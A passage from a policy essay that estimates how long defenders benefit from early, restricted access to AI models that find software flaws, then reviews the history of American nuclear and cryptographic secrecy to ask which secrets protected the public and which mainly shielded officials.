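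The first version of their paper, in July 2017, gave a rate of nearly 20% for 2016, and people still use 20%. The authors revised the paper that October because some of Chrome's apparent duplicates had come from automatic testing software or from one person reporting twice. Their corrected rate is 12.7% overall and 21.9% for Android. The table also shows the effect of AI making rediscovery ten times faster, which in the formula is the same as replacing 30 days with 300.

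| Share rediscovered in a year | Flaws others find in 30 days, out of 1,000 | The same if rediscovery is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 5 | 47 |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, corrected) | 11 | 106 |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, first version) | 18 | 168 |

The tenfold increase is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. It is plausible because attackers and defenders may run similar models on the same code, and those models may find the same mistakes. Both studies predate AI models that could find such mistakes.

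Both yearly rates also have problems. Ablon and Bogart's data came from one private group, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that it showed how often flaws became public, whereas critics worry mostly about foreign agencies that find flaws and keep them secret. The security blogger hboeck argued that nobody could calculate such a rate without knowing every flaw that every other group held. Herr and colleagues' data has a different bias because it covers people who report flaws, often for a reward, and who have little reason to report one after a patch is out.

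The formula's weakest assumption is that rediscoveries happen at a steady pace. In Herr and colleagues' data, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. By then, a second person had reported 6.9% of Chrome flaws and 13.9% of Android flaws, or 69 and 139 out of 1,000. The formula gives only 9 and 20. Several people are likely to find an easy flaw at about the same time, while a hard one may stay secret for years. The flaws Ablon and Bogart studied seem to have been hard to find, since outsiders found less than 1% of them in 90 days. If AI models make hard flaws easy to find, the higher figures are the better guide.

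The same calculation can include repairs. If we assume that software makers take a median of 60 days to fix a flaw, and so fix half of the remaining flaws every 60 days, they would fix about 290 of the 1,000 flaws within the 30-day window. About 710 would still be open when attackers got the model. With a median of two weeks, about 230 would still be open. With a median of six months, which may be closer to what happened in open-source software, about 890 would be.

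Even the highest figure in the table, 168, is much smaller than the 710 flaws left open when the window closes. Defenders would therefore gain more from faster repairs than from stricter secrecy during the window. Funding open-source maintainers might improve security more than an extra week of government testing.

The calculation also overstates the benefit of a head start, because it counts a flaw as fixed once the maker has written a patch. Users may install the patch much later, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

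The calculation also assumes that software makers hear about the flaws on the first day. The 30 days in the American executive order come before trusted partners receive the model. If officials spend that time measuring what the model can do and don't report any flaws to software makers, the 30 days won't lead to any fixes.

### How long attackers stay behind

Attackers can use an open model without permission, and they can often remove its safeguards. A head start therefore lasts at most roughly as long as open models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

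A head start is currently limited to about half a year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and simulated attacks against whole networks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The best of them was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On the short tasks it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, but on the simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November.

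CAISI, the American testing body, also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as level with Opus 4.6's. In its full assessment, it still found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from October, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on cyber tasks. This suggests the gap has not kept shrinking since the summer, although the two groups use different tests.

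Comparisons across all subjects give a shorter lag. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. Such figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers could not have seen.

Mythos may have given a longer head start than usual because it was so far ahead of the trend. At the usual lag, an open model with the same abilities would have been due in October or November 2026. But AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump as Mythos and GPT-5.5.

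Six months would be much more useful to defenders than 30 days. With a median repair time of 60 days, software makers would fix about 875 of the 1,000 flaws in six months. If the median were six months, they would fix 500. Either window would help little with weaknesses in encryption, because replacing encryption can take more than a decade.

Attackers might also catch up sooner than the lag suggests. They could steal a model, find a way around the safeguards on a closed one, or belong to a state with a strong model of its own. A rival developer could release something similar with weaker safeguards. Anthropic expected that many companies would soon build models as capable as Mythos. Relying on the full six months is therefore risky, especially because the American framework excludes open models.

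### Which benefits need exclusive access or secret rules?

Fixing flaws requires keeping attackers away from the model for a time, but the state does not have to be the only user. Most of the repairs in Glasswing came from the people who owned or maintained the software, and a government that kept the model to itself would have left them out. The best group of users is as large as it can be without letting attackers in. Adding users makes leaks more likely, so the trade-off depends on who can be trusted with the model, and that question applies to companies as much as to agencies.

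To warn hospitals and power companies, officials need early access to the model and then need to share the warnings widely. They can tell a hospital to tighten its logins without giving it the model or even saying which model prompted the warning.

Classified knowledge is a stronger reason for secrecy. If officials published a test based on a foreign unit's methods, the unit would learn that someone had been watching it. Publishing exact test questions would also let developers train models on the answers, which would make the scores useless. Officials even have some reason to keep the threshold for review secret, because a developer that knew the exact number might aim just below it.

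Protecting against theft also requires some secrecy, for example about the layout of secure data centres. It does not require giving the government a copy of the weights, and an extra copy could itself be stolen.

None of this explains why the rest of the American rules have to be secret. An attacker would gain very little from knowing who reviews a model, how a developer starts the process, what an agency may do with its access or how long a decision can take. AISI publishes a lot about its own tests. Its July comparison described 70 hacking tasks by type and difficulty, gave the computing budget for each attempt and named the models that succeeded.

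## What did classifying nuclear knowledge achieve, and what did it hide?

The United States has controlled knowledge of nuclear weapons since the 1940s, long enough to compare the results with the reasons officials gave. The main history, Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), examines what he calls a secrecy regime, meaning the ideas, habits and organisations that let some people know something and keep it from others. Wellerstein never sought a security clearance and worked largely from declassified documents.

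The purpose of nuclear secrecy kept changing, Wellerstein explains in his reply to a set of essays on the book in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023). Physicists first hoped to keep Nazi scientists from thinking about chain reactions. Later aims included keeping Congress from cancelling the bomb project, surprising Japan, staying ahead of the Soviet Union and keeping weapons from terrorists. He argues that secrecy is very hard to undo once a government has created offices to enforce it.

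### Physicists censor themselves

In December 1938, German chemists discovered fission, in which some uranium atoms split and release energy when hit by a neutron. If each split releases enough new neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction follows. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been looking for such a reaction since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other.

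Szilard tried again in New York in early 1939. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled writing on 2 February to Frédéric Joliot, France's leading nuclear physicist, to suggest that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately. Enrico Fermi, who was running the main American experiments at Columbia University, answered the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered it cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it more cautious to assume that it would work.

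By mid-March the Columbia and Paris groups had both found that fission releases neutrons, and the French had published. Szilard and his friends then telegraphed Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

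Joliot refused. According to Weart, he disliked secrecy on principle, and his group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power. An American news service had also wrongly reported that scientists in Washington had already announced the French result. The French doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany.

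On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. The pact ended because it needed every leading group to join and one refused.

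Self-censorship worked better in 1940, when German armies were overrunning western Europe. Szilard held back his calculations for a nuclear reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could turn the common form of uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Weart describes the paper as a prescription for the easiest route to a bomb. But in June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the process.

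The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, win over journal editors. Without government involvement, the editors sent papers on uranium to a committee of physicists, which decided what to hold back. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so the authors would get credit.

One result that Columbia withheld may have mattered a great deal. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. Later that year German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never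 got enough of it.

Weart says only that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. A second German measurement could have corrected the mistake, and a working reactor would still have left Germany a long way from a bomb. Even so, this is about as good a case for secrecy as the nuclear record contains, because an enemy needed a single number that few laboratories could measure, and keeping it secret did the public almost no harm.

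### The Manhattan Project and the Smyth Report

In 1942 the US Army took charge of building the atomic bomb, an effort which became known as the Manhattan Project. Its head, General Leslie Groves, told workers only what they needed for their own tasks. He also used codenames, background checks, phone taps, press censorship and false stories. About half a million people worked on the project during the war, according to a review of Wellerstein's book in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

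These measures were better at keeping out American politicians than Soviet spies. Harry Truman had looked into rumours of the project as a senator but learned about the bomb only 12 days after he became president. Stalin already knew. Groves feared that Congress would cut off the money or subject the project's leaders to long investigations, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on Wellerstein's book. After the war, Groves told Congress that his security force had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions, and had paid less attention to finding disloyal staff. The force caught no spies at all at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, as Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?*

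Days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the army published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a detailed account of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It even described Szilard's failed pact. Some officials supported the release because they thought citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and some because they expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents anyway. Groves also wanted a clear line between what former employees could and could not discuss. Without one, he expected a stream of leaks that he could not control.

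Smyth wrote mostly about physics, much of which scientists already knew, and left out much of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Soviet engineers still used his report as a primer and a checklist of problems to solve, according to the historian Michael Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes. They learned from it how large the American effort had been and which methods had worked. Gordin thinks the critics who called it too revealing were "more right than wrong". But a government that had just destroyed two cities could hardly have said nothing, and much of what helped Soviet planners was the news that a bomb was possible.

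### Secret from birth

After the war, many scientists and some officers wanted to loosen the rules. In April 1946, according to APS News (2024), the editor of the journal *Physical Review* received a statement that the army wanted to release useful scientific information where it could safely do so. That same year, while Congress was debating who should control atomic energy, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which pushed Congress towards stricter secrecy.

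The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both built the weapons and was responsible for their safety. The Act also created the category of Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using it to generate power. Someone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

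Ordinary classification starts when an official decides that a government document should be secret. Restricted Data is secret without any such decision until officials declassify it, which is why people call it "born secret". The statute's text makes no exception for a private citizen who works out such information alone.

A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, kept the category but let private companies with clearances work on nuclear power. President Eisenhower wanted to promote peaceful uses of the atom abroad, and the AEC declassified large amounts of research for international conferences in Geneva in 1955 and 1958. The proceedings ran to 16 volumes for the first conference and 33 for the second, according to the essays by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues. Commercial and diplomatic interests opened up far more information than reformers had in the 1940s.

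### Did secrecy delay the Soviet bomb?

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to a profile on the website Scientific Russia. By withholding their results, the Western physicists had revealed that the results were important. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the research there, so the letter was one warning among several.

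The best-known spy, Klaus Fuchs, was a German physicist and communist who took refuge in Britain and later worked at Los Alamos. He confessed to a British investigator in January 1950 and received the maximum sentence of 14 years in prison, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. Ted Hall, who was 19 when he offered his services to the Soviet Union, separately passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Soviet leaders could compare his account with Fuchs's and be more confident that the design was not an American trick. The bomb they tested on 29 August 1949 was a copy of it.

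Estimates of the time that spying saved vary widely:

| Who made the estimate | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, AEC chairman, in 1950 | One to two years, from Fuchs alone |
| Georgy Flerov, looking back | One or two years at most |
| A recent estimate cited by History Today | Six months to two years, from Fuchs alone |
| David Holloway, historian of the Soviet bomb | About two to three years |
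| Michael Gordin | Possibly none, though it removed much uncertainty |

Dean's figure comes from a newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, and Flerov's from an interview in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). Flerov had a reason to give a low number, since Soviet scientists wanted credit for their own work. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* says these scientists were furious in the 1990s when former intelligence officers claimed that spies had made the bomb possible. The scientists admitted that intelligence had helped them avoid false trails but said it had left them many questions to solve.

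Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. Gordin is more sceptical of how much spying helped, because Soviet scientists had to check and adapt everything the spies sent. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. That seems right, although Holloway's dates are a judgement rather than a calculation.

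American forecasts are a poor guide to how much spying helped the Soviets build a bomb. In 1946 the CIA forecast a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to History Today. Analysts later thought one was unlikely before mid-1953, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. The Soviet test in 1949 therefore came as a shock. The analysts did not know about the spies, but they may also have underestimated Soviet scientists.

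All these estimates measure the effect of leaks. They suggest that if Groves had stopped every spy, the Soviet bomb would have arrived at most about three years later. They do not show how much the secrets he did keep delayed the bomb, because nobody knows how quickly the Soviet Union would have built one if the Americans had published everything.

Even a short delay to the Soviet bomb could have been valuable. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that Stalin backed North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he expected his new bomb to deter the Americans. If so, another two years without a bomb might have postponed or prevented the Korean War. That depends on how much the bomb mattered to Stalin's decision, since he also had other things to weigh, including the communist victory in China in 1949.

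### Designs, materials and skill

Secrecy was only one of the barriers to building a bomb. The United States and Britain also tried to buy up the world's good uranium ore. The Soviet Union had poorer ore, which made it hard to produce the enriched uranium for the simplest type of bomb but was adequate for making plutonium. A plutonium bomb needs a more complicated design, in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides. The spies gave the Soviet Union such a design, so the failure of secrecy also weakened the control of materials.

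After the war, the United States withheld nuclear weapons information even from Britain, an ally that had helped develop the bomb. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out that a bomb was feasible with an amount of enriched uranium that a factory could produce. British scientists later worked at Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 nevertheless ended the exchange of weapons information with every foreign country. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and tested one off Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

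Britain went on to test hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful than atomic bombs. In July 1958, after Congress had amended the law, the two governments signed an agreement to share weapons information again. Exclusion had made Britain's program slower and more expensive but had not kept the country from becoming a nuclear power. The United States restored full cooperation only after Britain had shown that it could build the weapons alone, which gave other allies little reason to expect a reward for going without a bomb.

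By the 1960s American officials worried about which country would build a bomb next. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a few capable physicists could design a bomb from public information. It chose two men with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to records that the National Security Archive (2025) published, their task was to design a weapon with enough explosive power to give a small country "a significant effect" on its foreign relations.

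The organisers tried hard not to help. The physicists had to avoid classified material and could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might reveal that they were on the right track. They tested ideas by describing hypothetical experiments. The physicists chose a plutonium bomb over the easier uranium type partly because it was a more interesting problem, though two reviewers at the laboratory pointed out that a real government might prefer quick results.

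Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The report was detailed enough for a machine shop to make the bomb's parts. They learned only after their last briefing that the bomb would probably have worked, with an explosion on the same scale as the one at Hiroshima.

The experiment showed that secrecy about basic bomb design was a weak barrier by the mid-1960s, but not that just anyone could build a bomb. James Frank, a weapons designer who worked on the project, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of physicists with American doctorates. They could also run calculations on the laboratory's computers and use two decades of research published since 1942, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

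They also didn't have to make any plutonium. The report estimated that producing 50 kilograms would take a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, then several hundred staff and about $10 million a year. That is far more than the three person-years of design work required.

A country would also need practical skill. Frank dismissed the popular belief that someone could pass on the secret of the bomb in a few sheets of paper. Stolen blueprints might contain some basic facts, he argued, but understanding is much harder to transfer. Engineers learn by practice how to machine an unfamiliar metal, shape an explosive or recognise a bad measurement, and they often cannot write down everything they know. Scholars call this tacit knowledge, and it gives a country some protection even after its documents leak.

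The hydrogen bomb was a better candidate for secrecy. The physicist Hans Bethe thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no real secret, but he said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect", according to the Federation of American Scientists' review of Wellerstein's book. Dobson and Selden also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test. Yet by 1968 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested one. Secrecy may have delayed other countries, but every country with enough scientists, money and determination developed its own hydrogen bomb.

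The gas centrifuge made bomb materials harder to control. A centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins very fast and separates the uranium a bomb needs from the slightly heavier common kind. A centrifuge plant is smaller than the enrichment plants of the Manhattan Project and much easier to hide. The United States pressed West Germany and the Netherlands to keep their centrifuge research secret, but in the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole designs while working for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco.

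Pakistan built a bomb with the help of those designs, and Khan's network went on to supply Iran, Libya and North Korea, so centrifuge drawings were worth keeping secret. But a country could not enrich uranium with drawings alone, and Khan's customers also bought parts and equipment. Inspectors and customs officers could look for those goods, but they could not detect what an engineer had memorised.

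Wellerstein concludes that "the value of 'secrets' appears overblown", since the main obstacles to a bomb have been material and political, but he admits that he still doesn't know whether nuclear secrecy works. His uncertainty is reasonable, because secrecy, control of materials, treaties and alliances all operated at once. The evidence suggests that secrecy could delay a rival by months or perhaps a few years, especially when it protected a specific fact that the rival needed and could not easily find, but that it could not stop a capable state determined to have a bomb.

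### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government tried to use Restricted Data against *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine. Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, wanted to show that official secrecy about nuclear weapons was hollow. He interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedias, including an article by Edward Teller, one of the hydrogen bomb's inventors. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes how Morland turned what he learned into drawings of the inside of a hydrogen bomb, which *The Progressive* planned to publish.

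The Department of Energy, which had taken over the weapons programme, could either let a fairly accurate account of the hydrogen bomb appear in print or go to court and thereby confirm that the account was accurate. Officials offered to remove the sensitive parts of the article. The editors refused and welcomed a public fight over secrecy.

The government then sought a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication, which American courts very rarely grant. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But the Atomic Energy Act expressly let the government ask for an injunction to protect Restricted Data. Judge Robert Warren granted one in March 1979. He feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

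The government's case weakened over the next six months. The magazine's supporters found that officials had declassified some of the same information by mistake and left it on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. A government lawyer, quoted in the essays by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, admitted that "nobody could know" what was already public. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by the computer programmer Charles Hansen that contained much of what the government was trying to suppress. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

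Because the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled, it remains unsettled whether the "born secret" rule can lawfully apply to private citizens who work from public sources. The judge's order does not bind other courts, but no court has struck down the law either. This outcome partly suited officials, who kept a power that a higher court might have taken away. They have continued to use it outside government, most recently in 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

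The government's argument was also very hard for outsiders to test. It held that a person could create a secret by combining facts that were each public. This is sometimes true, since a good analyst can learn a lot from scattered clues. But officials can always say that some secret fact makes the combination dangerous, and the judge then depends heavily on experts who work for the side asking for secrecy.

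### Experiments on patients

Officials also kept secrets that would not have helped anyone build a bomb. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and then the AEC injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body absorbs and excretes it. The results helped set safety limits for workers who handled the metal. The doctors mostly chose patients they expected to die soon, but some had been misdiagnosed or lived for decades. The doctors almost never obtained informed consent.

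In an April 1947 memo, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify as secret any document that mentioned medical experiments on humans and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He gave no military reason, and the memo itself stayed secret until 1994.

Eileen Welsome of the *Albuquerque Tribune* publicly identified several of the patients in November 1993. The following month Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, began releasing large numbers of nuclear records. Clinton then appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which reported in October 1995.

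The committee found that between 1944 and 1974 the government had sponsored several thousand experiments that exposed people to radiation. Most involved small amounts of radioactive tracers that were unlikely to have caused physical harm, and many helped advance medicine. Others were seriously unethical, even by the standards of the time. The committee also concluded that officials had kept some records secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. Because patients and their families did not know what had happened, they could not sue, seek treatment or complain.

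### Fallout

Open-air nuclear tests released radioactive dust, called fallout, that the wind carried long distances. A Defense Department memo on its *Nuclear Test Personnel Review (NTPR)* counted some 235 such American tests between 1945 and 1962, involving about 220,000 military and civilian personnel. Officials had seen no reason to expect extra illness, because most recorded doses were within the limits of the time. The department dated the first indication of harm to 1977, when health investigators examined the case of a former participant with leukaemia.

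Many more people were exposed without going near a test. Fallout from the Nevada test site contained iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that settled on pasture. Cows ate the grass, and people who drank the milk absorbed the iodine into their thyroid glands. Young children received the highest doses because their thyroids are small and they drink a lot of milk.

Congress ordered a study in a law signed in January 1983, but the National Cancer Institute did not publish the results until 1997. The institute estimated that the roughly 160 million people living in the country during the tests received an average thyroid dose of about two rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. It later estimated that the exposure would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 extra thyroid cancers over those people's lifetimes, with a central figure of 49,000. The range is wide because researchers had to reconstruct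 doses decades later from weather records, fallout measurements and surveys of milk drinking. Most thyroid cancers are treatable, but with earlier warning parents could have avoided fresh milk for a few weeks while the iodine decayed.

After fallout damaged photographic film in 1951, the AEC began giving Kodak and other film makers advance notice of tests, according to a 1997 Senate hearing. It gave families no similar warning about radioactive iodine in milk. Scientists understood the danger from iodine less well in 1951 than they did ten years later, which excuses some of the early silence but does not explain why the public had to wait until 1997 for national estimates of exposure.

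Officials had one good reason to be careful with fallout data. The dust from a hydrogen bomb contains clues to how the bomb works, and foreign scientists collected it to find them, so a detailed chemical analysis might have helped a rival. But a warning that milk from a particular county was unsafe would have revealed very little, particularly since a foreign government could detect a large explosion for itself.

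### An accident report

The government gained its strongest protection in court from a case about an aeroplane crash. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians who died sued for compensation and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, claiming the report would reveal military secrets. It would not show it even to the trial judge in private, so the judge ruled for the widows.

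The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. The justices said judges should not leave control of evidence to "the caprice of executive officers", but they accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the report. They worried that even a private reading by a judge could endanger security. The widows settled for about three-quarters of what the trial court had awarded them. *Reynolds* became the leading precedent for the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit and can end the suit.

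The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s. Sudha Setty, a law professor, explains in her essay for Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues that the report contained no details of the secret equipment but did contain evidence that the plane lacked standard safeguards. The families went back to court, claiming the government had deceived the justices. An appeals court rejected the claim in 2005. It accepted that the Air Force might have meant to protect information about how the bomber worked, not only the equipment on board.

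That reading is possible, since the bomber was still in service in 1953. But the judge could have read the report, removed the technical details, and let the widows see the evidence of negligence. The justices would then not have had to rely on trust. Wellerstein finds it remarkable that one branch of government gave so much power to another on trust alone.

### Which secrets protected the public?

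These secrets differed in what someone could have done with the information. A hostile government could have used the carbon measurement, the design of the plutonium bomb or Khan's centrifuge drawings to build weapons. Keeping them secret protected the public, even if it only gained time. The names of the plutonium patients and the evidence of missing safeguards on a bomber would not have helped a foreign government build weapons. Keeping those secret protected officials and their institutions from lawsuits, criticism and lost budgets.

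In 1947 the United States had so few atomic bombs that David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the president the number in person rather than write it down. Publishing it would have shown the Soviet Union how weak the American arsenal was. But secrecy also kept almost everyone else from asking whether military plans made sense with so few bombs to carry them out.

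Classification even kept information from the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear weapons. In 1951 its members wanted to know how many weapons the country had, of what kinds and where. They were legally entitled to the information and had a guarded vault to keep it in. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, the defence secretary, George Marshall, had already refused an earlier request, saying that telling them would endanger national security.

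## What happened when the NSA asked to review cryptography research?

When university researchers began to publish important work on codes in the 1970s, the NSA had little legal power over the ideas. It also had no materials to control, because cryptography needs mostly mathematicians, whereas a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard. Over the next 25 years, American officials tried to slow the spread of strong encryption through patent law, research grants, a voluntary review of papers and export controls.

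### Agreeing on a secret in public

People who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key, which they might send by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two strangers could agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap.

Suppose Alice and Bob publicly choose the numbers 2 and 11. Alice secretly picks 3, raises 2 to that power and gets 8. Bob secretly picks 4 and gets 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when he divides it by 11. They send each other the 8 and the 5. Alice raises Bob's 5 to the power 3 and gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 4. Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 4 and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4. Both now have the key, 4, without having sent it. An eavesdropper could easily work out the secret numbers when they are this small, but real systems use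 numbers hundreds of digits long.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon designed RSA, a public-key system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977. The three offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and got 7,000 requests, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

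The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not seen any secret work. But according to an internal history that the agency declassified in 2009, it still "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified". *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article by Bomgardner from the NSA's history centre, recounts that James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, had already come up with the basic idea of public-key encryption in secret.

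### A letter about arms exports

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to host a conference with more of them. He warned that publishing such work might break weapons export law, since the government counted encryption as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

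Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. Schwartz thought publication was legal but couldn't promise that a court would agree. Hellman recalled Schwartz saying that Stanford would defend him, but "we can't go to jail for you". Two of Hellman's students had planned to present papers that October. On Schwartz's advice, Hellman spoke for them while they stood on the stage, because a tenured professor could cope better with a long court case. The government took no action.

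In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers told President Carter's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional if they required researchers to get permission before publishing their own ideas about cryptography. The department did not publish this opinion, and for almost two years researchers worried about a legal threat that the government's own lawyers thought weak. A House subcommittee published the opinion in February 1980, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

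### Davida and the voice scrambler

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a device for encrypting computer data. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, at the NSA's request, Davida was ordered not to discuss the principles of his device with anyone except federal agents. The penalty for violating the order could be two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

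The order was almost impossible to obey. The department's secretary may already have sent Davida's technical report to anyone who had asked for it, and Davida had put some of the material in a grant proposal. He also had to name the people he had sent the report to, and he worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it.

The university's chancellor protested, newspapers covered the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June. *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) credits the withdrawal to the university's contacts and explains that the foundation never used the formal appeal process. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers who had tried to suppress material that was already public. He set up a committee of more senior staff to review such requests.

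Also in April, the NSA obtained an order against Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors, who had designed a cheap scrambler to keep telephone and radio conversations private. This time Inman took responsibility. His reviewers had disagreed, and he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" in doubtful cases. Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy.

Senator Warren Magnuson asked for the inventors to have a hearing. They never got one, but the government withdrew the order on 11 October. Reason's *Data Privacy* quotes the NSA's explanation that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived". A reader commenting on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, pointed out that nine days after the withdrawal, the inventors would have lost the right to use their original filing date when applying for patents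 abroad.

### How a secrecy order works

Both orders relied on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Patent Office screens every application against defence agencies' lists of sensitive technologies and shows those agencies anything that seems relevant. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office has to issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent.

In the 1979 fiscal year, the office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 orders. All but 43 of the orders covered work that the government or its contractors had already marked as secret.

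An order lasts for a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. In 1980 the NSA was still keeping a 1933 application secret. Some orders mainly prevent unlawful exports, while others require inventors to treat their work like any other classified material, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

Inventors can appeal a secrecy order to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Between 1958 and 1980, only three appeals reached the Commerce Department, and in each case the government withdrew the order before the Secretary had to decide. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors had made only 29 claims for compensation since 1945, though the government had imposed tens of thousands of orders. An inventor who cannot describe a product to buyers has trouble proving what it would have earned.

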